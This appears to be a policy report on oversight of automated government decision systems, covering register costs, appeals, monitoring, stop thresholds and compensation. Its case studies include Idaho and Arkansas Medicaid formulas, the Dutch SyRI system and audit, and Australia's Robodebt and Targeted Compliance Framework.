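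The duty applies to federal agencies and many private companies, but the Privacy Act generally doesn't cover state agencies or local councils. Compliance may also be poor, judging by an earlier rule that has required federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or contain little substance.

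### What an accurate register costs a small council

Governments rarely state what this work costs. The Dutch economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) says only that it will cover the cost from its existing budget. The table gives a rough estimate for the example council, assuming it has ten systems, needs 12 hours to research, write and check each entry, and adds or substantially changes two systems a year.

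| Task | Hours in the first year | Hours in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every department what it uses | 40 | 20 |
| Write new entries | 120 | 24 |
| Check each entry twice a year, at two hours a time | 0 | 40 |
| Answer questions from the public | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 176 | 100 |

At €60 an hour, including overheads, this comes to about €10,600 in the first year and €6,000 a year after that. The 12-hour estimate is the least certain figure. If vendors are slow to answer and each entry takes twice as long, the work takes 296 hours in the first year.

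The estimate leaves out impact assessments. If three of the ten systems need one and the council has never done any, the assessments might take another 240 hours, at 80 hours each. The council should do them whether or not it publishes anything.

Even with the assessments, the register takes far less staff time than reviewing the flags from a single fraud tool, which takes officials 3,000 hours a year. The 40 hours for checking entries are the easiest to cut, because nobody complains at first when an entry goes out of date. To keep entries accurate, whoever receives the vendor's change notices should also be responsible for updating the register.

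Sharing the work would reduce the cost further. When one organisation runs the same check for many municipalities, as Stichting Inlichtingenbureau does, it can write the technical description once for all of them. Each council then adds only its own details, such as who reviews a signal, how long they have for each case, and whom a claimant can phone.

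## Appeals, courts, ombudsmen and auditors

A person who thinks a decision is wrong has to find someone with the power to change it. The usual route has up to five steps, and each one depends on somebody knowing how the system reached its result.

| Step | What should happen | What goes wrong if the agency cannot explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency tells the person what it decided and how to challenge it | The letter gives a new figure, and the person can't tell whether it is a mistake |
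| Reasons | The agency gives the facts and the rule behind the decision | Staff can say only that the computer produced the figure |
| Internal review | Another official looks at the case again | The reviewer checks the data entry and leaves the formula alone |
| Merits review | An independent reviewer makes the decision afresh | The reviewer cannot work out the right figure |
| Court | A judge decides whether the decision or the rule is lawful | The person's lawyers have to take the formula apart, often at their own expense |

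A public body can give good reasons for a decision without describing the software. The example council could write: "You declared rent of €650 a month. Your tenancy agreement says €610, so we used €610." A claimant with a newer agreement would know at once what to send.

Two American cases show what happens without such reasons. Both concern Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which pays carers so disabled people can live at home instead of in an institution.

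### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Idaho sets a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lives in the community. An assessor visits, fills in a form about the person's needs and enters the answers into a computer. According to the ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before it counted her other needs.

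In July 2011 the state changed the constant, the variables and their weights. Many budgets fell, and the letters gave only the new amount, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015), a legal research service. One man's budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, as his lawyer told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023). When Eppink asked how the state calculated the budgets, its lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret". He sued in 2012, and within weeks the court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. Eppink's team questioned several officials under oath, but none could explain the cuts, and each named a colleague who might be able to.

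His team paid three experts more than $40,000 to reconstruct the system. The department had started with 3,512 past records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody, missing data or impossible values, such as a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21 per cent of the original total. The department argued that 733 was enough for reliable statistics. The judge, Lynn Winmill, thought that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones, and one region was in fact badly under-represented.

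The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little, but they had never checked who these people were. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

Appeals could not make up for this. A person first had to convince a manager that their "health and safety" required more money. Neither the law nor the department had defined that phrase, and a manager who refused gave no reasons. A hearing officer could then send the case back but could not change the budget. The person also could not use the completed assessment booklet at the hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Yet a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

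Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes something away. To decide which safeguards due process required, he weighed three things: what the person stood to lose, how far better procedures would reduce the risk of error, and what they would cost the government. He gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

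1. Let people see the relevant parts of the assessment booklet and use them on appeal.
2. Find a suitable representative for everyone before confirming a cut.
3. Define "health and safety" and list the evidence a person needs.
4. Improve the formula and test it regularly.

Seven years later the case was still in court. The state had chosen a new assessment whose publisher sold the manual for $130 but would not let Medicaid recipients see it. In September 2023 another judge ruled that the state must disclose the manual to people appealing their budgets or use a different assessment (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The temporary order that restored the old budgets probably helped the claimants more than any later ruling, because it let them keep their care while the case continued.

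### Arkansas's home-care formula

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm. The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) describes how nurses then asked 286 questions and the software assigned each person to a level with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from eight hours a day to about four, and her assessor told her, "that's what the computer is showing me."

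About half of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the claimants. The lawyer also found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the department's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

The lawsuits uncovered two kinds of mistake. Some were assessors' errors, such as recording that a man with two amputations had no mobility problem because he could use a wheelchair. A careful internal reviewer could have caught that error from the file. Finding the other kind required examining the algorithm itself. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, so hundreds of people lost some of their hours.

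The first court victory, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), helped one person, Ethel Jacobs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the state had not given her adequate notice, but it rejected her argument that the system lacked clear standards. Jacobs died 11 days after the ruling, aged 90 (Davis, *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*).

Seven other people then sued in a state court, arguing that the department had not given the public the notice state law required when it switched to the algorithm. Their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them and held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. This matters when a rule itself is at fault, because an internal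 appeal would have taken months and left the rule in place.

In May 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department got an emergency rule approved the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The judge found the department in contempt of court, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to two because an emergency rule was a proper rule. The legislature, rather than the courts, got rid of the algorithm. The replacement rated 30 per cent of people ineligible for any care and led to another lawsuit. The state settled that lawsuit in 2023 for $460,000 and promised improvements for about 11,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

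The legal argument that wins a case determines how much the agency has to fix. The Arkansas claimants won a statewide ban by arguing a procedural point that was fairly easy to prove, but the department could satisfy the court by correcting its paperwork. In Idaho, the lawyers had to prove that the formula was unreliable, which took years, and the court then ordered the state to improve it.

Brant Fries, the professor who designed the Arkansas algorithm, told The Guardian that it was never meant to calculate how much care people need, only to divide whatever money the state provides as fairly as possible. That aim is reasonable, but a version that miscounts cerebral palsy does not achieve it. Fries had also advised states to phase in cuts and let staff adjust the results, and said Arkansas did not listen. He was less worried that few people could understand the algorithm. "My washing machine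 isn't simple," he says in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, a health policy institute. But a person whose care hours have halved cannot tell whether the formula worked in the way that a washing machine's owner can check whether the clothes are clean.

A similar dispute is under way in Nebraska, where a man whose condition had not improved lost 35 per cent of his funding after an assessment with a related tool. His lawsuit combines the Idaho and Arkansas arguments, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. In August 2026 the state hired a consultancy to review the tool (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). Advocates asked the governor to pause the cuts until the review was finished.

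### SyRI: a system with no decision to appeal

People in Idaho and Arkansas at least knew that their care had been reduced. The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), or "system risk indication", flagged people who seemed worth investigating for fraud, and nobody notified them. Municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. SyRI then generated risk reports, which the ministry could keep for up to two years. People could ask whether they were in the register of reports. Four of the five SyRI projects launched from 2015 onwards covered particular neighbourhoods.

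Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union joined them. They challenged the legislation itself, so they did not need to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* notes that the court accepted that the state had a pressing need to detect fraud. But the court found the use of SyRI too hard to understand and verify to justify the intrusion, so the legislation had no binding effect.

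The Dutch state had not shown even the judges SyRI's risk model, its indicators or the data it used, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British legal charity JUSTICE. The court warned that SyRI might discriminate against poorer people or migrants, but could not check whether it did.

The Idaho claimants had to obtain the formula and prove that it was bad, whereas the state lost in The Hague because it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. The Dutch approach is much easier on claimants, who rarely have $40,000 for experts, but it meant that nobody learned how often SyRI was wrong.

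### Why a low number of appeals proves little

A low appeal rate can be badly misleading when an agency cites it as evidence that its system works. In Robodebt, the tribunal's first tier made roughly one ruling on income averaging for every 800 people who received an unlawful claim. Most recipients plainly did not reach the tribunal, but some of them will have complained or had their debts changed, so the ruling count understates how many objected.

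The Idaho court's evidence helps explain why so few people appeal. Many participants could not read the notice, and 859 had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. A hearing took two to four hours, and collecting medical reports and persuading witnesses to come took many more. The state did not specifically pay anyone to help. A typical housing claimant faces fewer obstacles than these participants did, but still has to understand the letter, find the right documents and meet the deadline.

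People who appeal are not typical either, as with Australia's aged care reviews. Idaho officials once reconsidered budgets by hand and increased 62 per cent of those they reviewed. The department thought only 10 to 15 per cent of all budgets were too low. Even if the true share was somewhat higher, the gap suggests that people with strong cases were much more likely to ask for a review.

Suppose the example council receives 200 appeals a year about its 40,000 claims and decides 120 of those appeals in the claimant's favour. If every justified appeal succeeds, the estimated total number of wrong decisions depends entirely on what share of the people affected appeal.

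| Share of wrongly treated people who appeal | Wrong decisions in the year | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 3% |
| 2% | 6,000 | 15% |

The council cannot tell from its appeals which row describes its situation. To find out, it would have to check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

#### When settling a case hides the fault

An agency that grants individual appeals may still leave a faulty rule in place for everyone else. Idaho officials raised individual budgets without correcting the formula. In the Robodebt case, the department dropped one woman's debt before a court could rule on income averaging.

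In the mid-2000s, programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, and some pregnant women were refused Medicaid as a result. If one of them had won an appeal, the others would still have had no coverage.

Settling is often right for the person appealing, who needs the money now. The council can settle and still record which rule, data source or assessor caused the mistake. If a rule caused it, the council should look for everyone else it applied that rule to, including people who missed the deadline to appeal.

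### What outside bodies can do

Courts can stop a system, but somebody has to sue first, and judges can be wrong for years, as Dutch judges were when they upheld demands for full repayment of childcare benefit. Ombudsmen and auditors can start work without a lawsuit, though their exact powers vary by country.

| Body | What starts its work | What it can examine | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
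| Court | A lawsuit | The evidence that the parties produce | Overturn a decision or ban a system |
| Ombudsman | A complaint, or its own decision | The agency's files and staff | Recommend changes and publish its findings |
| Public auditor | Its own work plan | The system, its data and the controls around it | Recommend changes and report to parliament |

An ombudsman is free to use and can look for patterns across many complaints, but depends on agencies to disclose information and accept recommendations. Officials misled Australia's ombudsman over Robodebt, and in 2026 the health department only noted the ombudsman's main recommendation on aged care, rather than accepting it.

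#### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Auditors can examine a system that nobody has complained about. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office despite its name, did this in 2022. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors first wrote one in consultation with public bodies. They then chose nine algorithms in use, some simple and some complex, taking into account their effect on the public and the risk of misuse. Three met every requirement: one that matches traffic fines to number plates, one that checks benefit payments and one that assesses whether people are medically fit to drive. The other six did not (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

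| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checked whether a foreigner was already registered | No agreement with the outside supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assessed passport photographs | The same, and no way to verify the results independently |
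| Toeslagen | Awarded housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Decided on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An unnoticed change to a rule or a record could alter many people's payments, and an individual appeal would probably not reveal it.

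The results are also evidence that algorithms can be controlled, since one of the three that passed makes partly automated decisions about people's medical fitness. But passing does not prove that every decision was right, because an organisation can keep good control of a badly designed rule.

The digital affairs minister acted on the findings at once, but the auditors called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The auditors could only urge the responsible minister to intervene.

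#### Whether watchdogs have the skills

Public auditors have had little guidance on how to examine algorithms, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* in the INTOSAI Journal. They can now copy the Dutch framework, but they still need people who can apply it. Local audit offices also can't count on national help. After Rotterdam's audit office warned about the city's welfare model, a member of parliament asked about local governments' algorithms. The interior minister declined to order a national inquiry, partly because such investigations were up to the municipalities, according to Compact, a Dutch magazine. A small municipality could therefore be the only body expected to investigate its own software.

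It is harder to establish how many ombudsmen employ anyone who can test software. Those without such staff could hire experts for individual cases, as the Idaho lawyers hired a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid funding and another in developmental disability. They can also ask the agency to run 20 invented cases through the system and explain each result. If nobody at the agency can do this, the ombudsman has found a serious problem.

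A consultancy that the agency hires, as in Nebraska, may have technical skills a watchdog lacks. But the agency is the client and can set the questions, so the consultancy should at least publish the instructions it received with its findings.

### What appeals cost the example council

If the example council receives 200 appeals a year and each takes three hours, it needs 600 hours of staff time, or a little over 40 per cent of one official's year. At €60 an hour, this costs €36,000. The official who reviews an appeal should not be the one who made the original decision, and must have the power to replace it.

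Three hours per appeal is enough only if the official can quickly find out how the system reached its result. If each appeal took two more hours of correspondence with the vendor, the total would rise to 1,000 hours. Recording the cause of each successful appeal takes only ten hours a year, at five minutes for each of 120 cases.

The number of appeals may also grow. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If these models helped three times as many claimants to appeal, the council would need 1,800 hours, more than one full-time official could work. Some of the extra appeals would be weak, but others would come from people with a good case who previously could not put it into writing.

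## Monitoring, stopping and compensating

Appeals show a council only the errors that people challenge, so it also has to look for errors that nobody has reported. A system that passed every test before launch can still go wrong if parliament amends the law, a data supplier changes a field or the vendor updates the software.

### Checking a live system

The example council could check 500 randomly chosen files a year. At 45 minutes each, this takes 375 hours, a little over a quarter of one official's year, and costs €22,500 at €60 an hour. The sample should include claims that the tool did not flag, for instance 300 of these and 200 flagged claims.

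To check how well officials review flagged files, a second official goes through the same files without seeing the first official's conclusions. Based on the council's tests, about 172 of the 200 should be false flags, so the council can count how many of those the first official wrongly confirmed.

The unflagged files show what the tool misses, including underpayments, which a fraud tool isn't designed to detect. The tests suggest that about two of the 300 files will be wrong. Chance alone would produce six or more in fewer than one year in 50, so a result that high probably means the tool or the caseload has changed.

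Checking 500 files a year covers only 50 flagged files from each of four groups, so the council will need several years of checks to compare the groups' error rates. In the meantime, it can calculate the share of each group that the tool flags each month. This covers every claim and costs almost nothing. The council can use a sudden rise to decide which files to check next, although a rise doesn't prove that the tool is wrong.

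The council should also log every override and the reason for it. If officials keep rejecting flags because a tenancy agreement has been renewed, for example, someone should correct the rule that produces those flags.

Random checks often miss rare faults. A random sample of 500 files would almost certainly include a fault that affects one claim in 100, but would miss one that affects one in 1,000 about 60 per cent of the time. The council should therefore read every file with a severe outcome, such as a stopped benefit, if there are few enough of them.

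Finally, a named official should receive notice of every change in the law, the data or the vendor's software, and rerun the council's saved test cases before the change takes effect. If the law has changed, somebody must first work out again what the correct results of those cases are. Two Australian agencies left out this step in 2022 and unlawfully stopped the benefits of 964 people.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

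The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) penalises people on unemployment and some other benefits who miss compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs a largely automated IT system. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a person can lose a payment:

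1. An employment services provider, usually an outside organisation under contract to DEWR, sets tasks such as appointments and job searches. If the person misses one without a valid reason, the provider records a demerit.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person. After five, Services Australia assesses whether they are capable of meeting their requirements. If they are, they enter the "penalty zone".
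3. In the penalty zone, any further failure suspends the payment immediately. A Services Australia official then asks whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
4. Without one, the person loses a week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. For the third, the software cancels the payment as soon as the official records the failure. The person must wait four weeks and apply again.

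#### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if a person in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software or told officials to make this further decision.

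DEWR's policy staff believed the amendment merely reflected existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, and described a meeting on the draft as "critically important". After that meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no change to the process, and Services Australia seems not to have pursued the matter.

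Quality checks at both agencies compared decisions with official guidance and software with its business rules. The guidance and the rules were out of date, so the cancellations passed, and checking a larger sample the same way would not have helped. All 985 cancellations had the same fault, so an official could have found it by checking a single file against the amended Act. There were only about 36 cancellations a month, so at 45 minutes each, one person could have read a month's cancellations in about 27 hours.

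A count of cancellations by group should also have led the agencies to ask questions. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but only 16 per cent of people using the provider-run service. The gap alone doesn't show what caused it.

#### Faults in the software

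DEWR also found five errors in the IT system, separate from the legal problem.

| Found | Fault | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 and June 2021 | Two errors kept people in the penalty zone too long | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | The fixes for those errors kept people in the penalty zone after a demerit had been removed | 73, with 99 wrong penalties |
| May 2024 | People entered the penalty zone before their capability assessment was complete | 88 |
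| September 2024 | People had two days too few to reconnect with their provider before cancellation | Still unknown in November 2024 |

DEWR fixed the first two errors in August and September 2023, more than three years after its IT staff noticed the first. The fixes caused the third error, which rerunning saved cases might have caught.

#### Ten months to stop

In September 2023, outside lawyers who were advising DEWR on another matter warned that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its secretary, the department's most senior official, paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations happened at an even rate, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 of those came after the draft advice.

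The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, but thought DEWR knew enough to do so by March 2024. The delay left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman about the pause until late November 2024, and its secretary first spoke about it publicly in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened people with cancellation.

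DEWR also had plenty of evidence that earlier steps were unreliable. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the penalty zone, and rejected 27 per cent of them. In one three-month period, it found that 51 per cent of the people it assessed could not meet their requirements. Many had disclosed new information, so the provider was not always at fault. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used these figures. DEWR first described an app that alerted it to suspicious patterns, such as a spike in one provider's demerits, then admitted that the app was unfinished.

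#### The reviews

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to check its IT system against the law and the department's policies. In mid-2025 Deloitte reported that the system was increasingly unstable and that it could not give assurance about the decisions the system produced. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that Deloitte did not examine human decisions or the systems at Services Australia. Even a favourable result would therefore have covered only part of the process.

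Deloitte (2025) later apologised for the quality of its report and admitted that it had not followed its own review procedures. It corrected faulty citations in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) and maintained that the errors did not affect the findings. The Ombudsman's separate investigation supports the report's main conclusion that the system did not match the law.

The 2022 Act had also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal safeguards on matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice. DEWR delayed the framework after the Robodebt Royal Commission to keep it consistent with wider government reforms. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have established it and revised it later. According to DEWR, the framework was still a draft in late October 2026.

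#### The penalties return

By March 2025, DEWR had paused several more penalties, but providers and automated systems could still suspend payments. On 26 October 2026 it restored two of the paused powers, so Services Australia can again cancel the payment of someone who does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspend the payment of someone who refuses suitable work. The power used for the 964 unlawful cancellations remains paused, probably until early 2027.

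In August, Simon Duggan, who became DEWR's secretary after the earlier pauses, wrote in his *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the department has to run the system as parliament enacted it, and that resumption would depend on IT changes, testing, better guidance and further safeguards. The duty to run the system is a serious argument for resuming, since officials cannot indefinitely suspend a law because they dislike it or find it difficult to apply.

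Five organisations on DEWR's own reference group objected in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They oppose the penalties in principle, but they also said that DEWR had not shown how its new process would prevent unlawful decisions and had not answered their legal questions. They pointed to the missing Digital Protections Framework and to phone waits of more than three hours for people seeking help with a penalty.

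The number of cancellations makes their concern more pressing. The statement says that officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause. At that rate, an error in 1 in 100 cases would cut off 800 people a year, nearly as many as the 2022 fault did in 27 months. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group that signed the statement, estimates from its own analysis that the agencies have illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people in total. The Ombudsman confirmed far fewer, but he investigated only one power.

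DEWR could answer part of the objection by publishing its test results and the error rate at which it would pause the penalties again.

### Setting stop thresholds

DEWR's secretary always had the power to pause cancellations, but the department had no rule for how much doubt justified a pause. The table suggests some rules for the example council. The numbers are starting points, which the council should adjust after a year of checks.

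| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A lawyer advises in writing that a step is probably unlawful | Pause that step the same day |
| A saved test case gives a wrong result after an update | Go back to the previous version |
| Officials wrongly confirm more than 20 per cent of the false flags in the recheck | Require a second official's approval before acting on any flag |
| Six or more of the 300 unflagged files are wrong | Find the cause within a month |
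| The share of one group that the tool flags rises by a quarter in three months | Stop using the flags if nobody can explain the rise within a month |

The council should name the person who must act on these signals, and a deputy for when that person is away. For a weaker legal doubt, such as the one DEWR heard in September 2023, the council could set a deadline of ten working days for pausing the step or recording why it continued.

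A rule this strict will sometimes stop a lawful system. That is usually acceptable for penalties and debt recovery, because the council can collect a valid debt a month late, while a family that loses its benefit may miss the rent. The same rule would be dangerous for software that pays people, so in those cases the council should keep paying the last correct amount while it investigates.

A public body should also practise stopping its automated decisions. DEWR paused automated payment cancellations under one power in July 2024, but did not pause those under a different power until September. Another 45 people lost their payments through the cancellations that continued.

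### What makes agencies stop

In 2022 the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University published *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems*, which identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or abandoned. The most common reason was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Protests, critical reporting and lawsuits were also common reasons, and many cancellations had more than one.

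This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that evidence of poor performance can persuade an agency to cancel a system even without a court order. But researchers will miss systems that agencies dropped quietly, and the study cannot show how many equally bad systems are still running.

In a later Dutch case, the education minister responded to outside pressure, halting the student finance agency's fraud algorithm in 2023 after journalists investigated it. In late 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Amsterdam also ended its welfare pilot in 2023, but it did so based on its own measurements, before it had much to repay.

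### The cost of repair

In November 2020, the Australian government settled the Robodebt class action for $112 million, on top of refunding the money it had collected and dropping the remaining unlawful debts. The court approved the settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants had lacked, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Compensation therefore totals $587 million, excluding refunds.

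Checking all 866,857 discrepancies by hand, at 45 minutes each, would have taken about 650,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would have cost about $65 million. Getting pay records from employers might have made the work several times slower, but even five times the hours would have cost about $325 million.

Dutch compensation is larger still per person. Since the end of 2020, the government has promised at least €30,000 to every recognised victim of the childcare benefits scandal. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. The minimum payments therefore come to at least €1.2 billion, without counting compensation for larger losses, cancelled debts or the staff who assess the claims. Toeslagen's deal to recoup €25 million a year would have brought in about €175 million over the seven years from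 2013 to 2019. The two sums don't cover exactly the same cases, but the gap is so wide that the mismatch hardly matters.

Agencies still spend too little on checking, partly because checks and compensation come from different budgets. A manager pays for checks now from the department's operating budget, while compensation comes years later, often from new funding, as it did when the Australian government funded payments for the TCF in its 2025–26 mid-year budget update.

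#### Why repair takes so long

The sums at stake in the TCF were small. By 1 December 2025, the agencies had repaid about $873,000 to 604 people, an average of $1,445. Yet DEWR did not contact the people affected until June 2025, 11 months after it stopped the cancellations.

DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances properly. Somebody therefore had to work out, up to three years later, what that official would have decided. If the file did not contain enough information, DEWR asked the person for more. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a further claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the mistake but the victims had to produce the evidence. The letters did not give the date of the cancellation.

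Dutch parents have faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Some debts date from the 2000s, and the files are often incomplete. Parents who lost more than €30,000 need an individual assessment, and many have waited far beyond the legal time limit.

The work also tends to fall to the organisation that caused the harm. The Dutch government first set up its recovery operation within the benefits administration, which had to recruit and train staff while still paying benefits. DEWR is handling compensation while it repairs the software, rewrites guidance and restarts penalties. In October 2026 it began sending batches of invitations to claim, so that it could keep up with the replies.

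Paying everyone affected a standard amount is faster than assessing each case. The Dutch government did roughly this with the students, returning their fines and repayments without asking each of them to prove discrimination. Some people who did break the rules will have got their money back. A flat sum can also be unfair, since €30,000 is generous to a parent who lost a few hundred euros but far too little for one who lost a house. A sensible compromise is to refund the money automatically, add a fixed amount for the delay, and individually assess only those who say they lost more.

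Even automatic refunds require the agency to know whom it harmed. Suppose the example council discovers that a wrong rule affected 1,000 claims. If its logs record which version of each rule the software applied, a database query can find those claims in an afternoon, and correcting them at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours. Without the logs, officials would have to check all 40,000 files, which would take one person 21 years at 45 minutes per file.

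## What minimum oversight capacity to require

A rule that makes public bodies hire more checkers will help only if a lack of checkers caused the earlier failures. Researchers have offered at least four explanations for those failures: too little skill and staff, pressure to save money, harsh law, and dishonesty. If oversight capacity includes the authority to stop a system, almost every failure could count as a shortage, because somebody lacked that authority or didn't use it. "Shortage" here therefore means only too few people with the skills and time to do the work.

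| Explanation | What it predicts | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of skill and staff | Nobody inside can explain the results, and hiring someone who can would help | Idaho and Arkansas care formulas | Robodebt after January 2015 |
| Pressure for savings | The agency drops checks that cost money or reduce recoveries | Robodebt, Michigan | Amsterdam, which wanted savings and still stopped |
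| Harsh law | People suffer even when staff and software follow the rules | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt, where the law protected people and the department broke it |
| Dishonesty | Officials hide what they know, so warnings have no effect | Robodebt | Australia's unlawful payment cancellations, which began with a misunderstanding |

### Whether a shortage caused the failures

The shortage explanation best fits the American care formulas. No staff in Idaho or Arkansas could explain the results, so one competent statistician with access to the formula might have prevented much of the harm.

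It works less well for Robodebt. *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2023) points out that Centrelink had long experience with complex IT. But Centrelink left the tax office, legal experts, the government's digital agency and the unions out of most of the design work, and launched the system despite warnings from staff. One customer-service officer first heard of it on television. The paper also says that nobody had tested whether the system overstated debts. The Royal Commission's evidence was more damning, showing that the department had compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014 and gone ahead despite the result.

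Money for staff was available too. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that the 2015 budget package that included Robodebt came with $240 million of extra spending, most of which went to Human Services for computers and more staff. An opinion article in InnovationAus blames a wider decline in the public service and argues that the Royal Commission neglected how technology, organisation and policy interact. That may be true, but a general decline can't explain why the department removed a check that its staff already knew how to do.

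In the Dutch case, the missing skill was keeping track of the reasoning behind decisions, which an agency cannot easily hire someone to do. Peeters and Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, argue that organisations can lose track of the reasoning behind their own decisions when they exchange data and analyse them with algorithms. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) gives an example. The tax authority used a checkbox called "1x1" to mark cases that needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been told, wrongly, that a tick meant proven fraud, so they refused personal payment plans to parents whose cases were ticked.

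Enbergs and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. The tax authority kept people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence on a monitoring list for 4.8 years on average. Being on the list led to more checks, and until 2019 the authority used data from the list to train and test its risk models. Extra staff in any one office would probably have missed both problems, because no office was responsible for the whole process from suspicion to debt.

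#### Savings and harsh law

Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024) conclude in *Robodebt* that the scheme's main purpose was to cut labour costs and recover more money. Whiteford explains that this tempted the government because a sum that hardly matters to the welfare system can matter a great deal to a treasurer. The $1.2 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation that the government agreed to in 2020 was less than 1 per cent of a year's welfare spending, but almost a quarter of the $5 billion budget surplus it had forecast for 2019–20. Recovering overpayments also seemed harmless because nobody was supposed to have had the money, whereas cutting benefit rates would have visibly hurt poor people.

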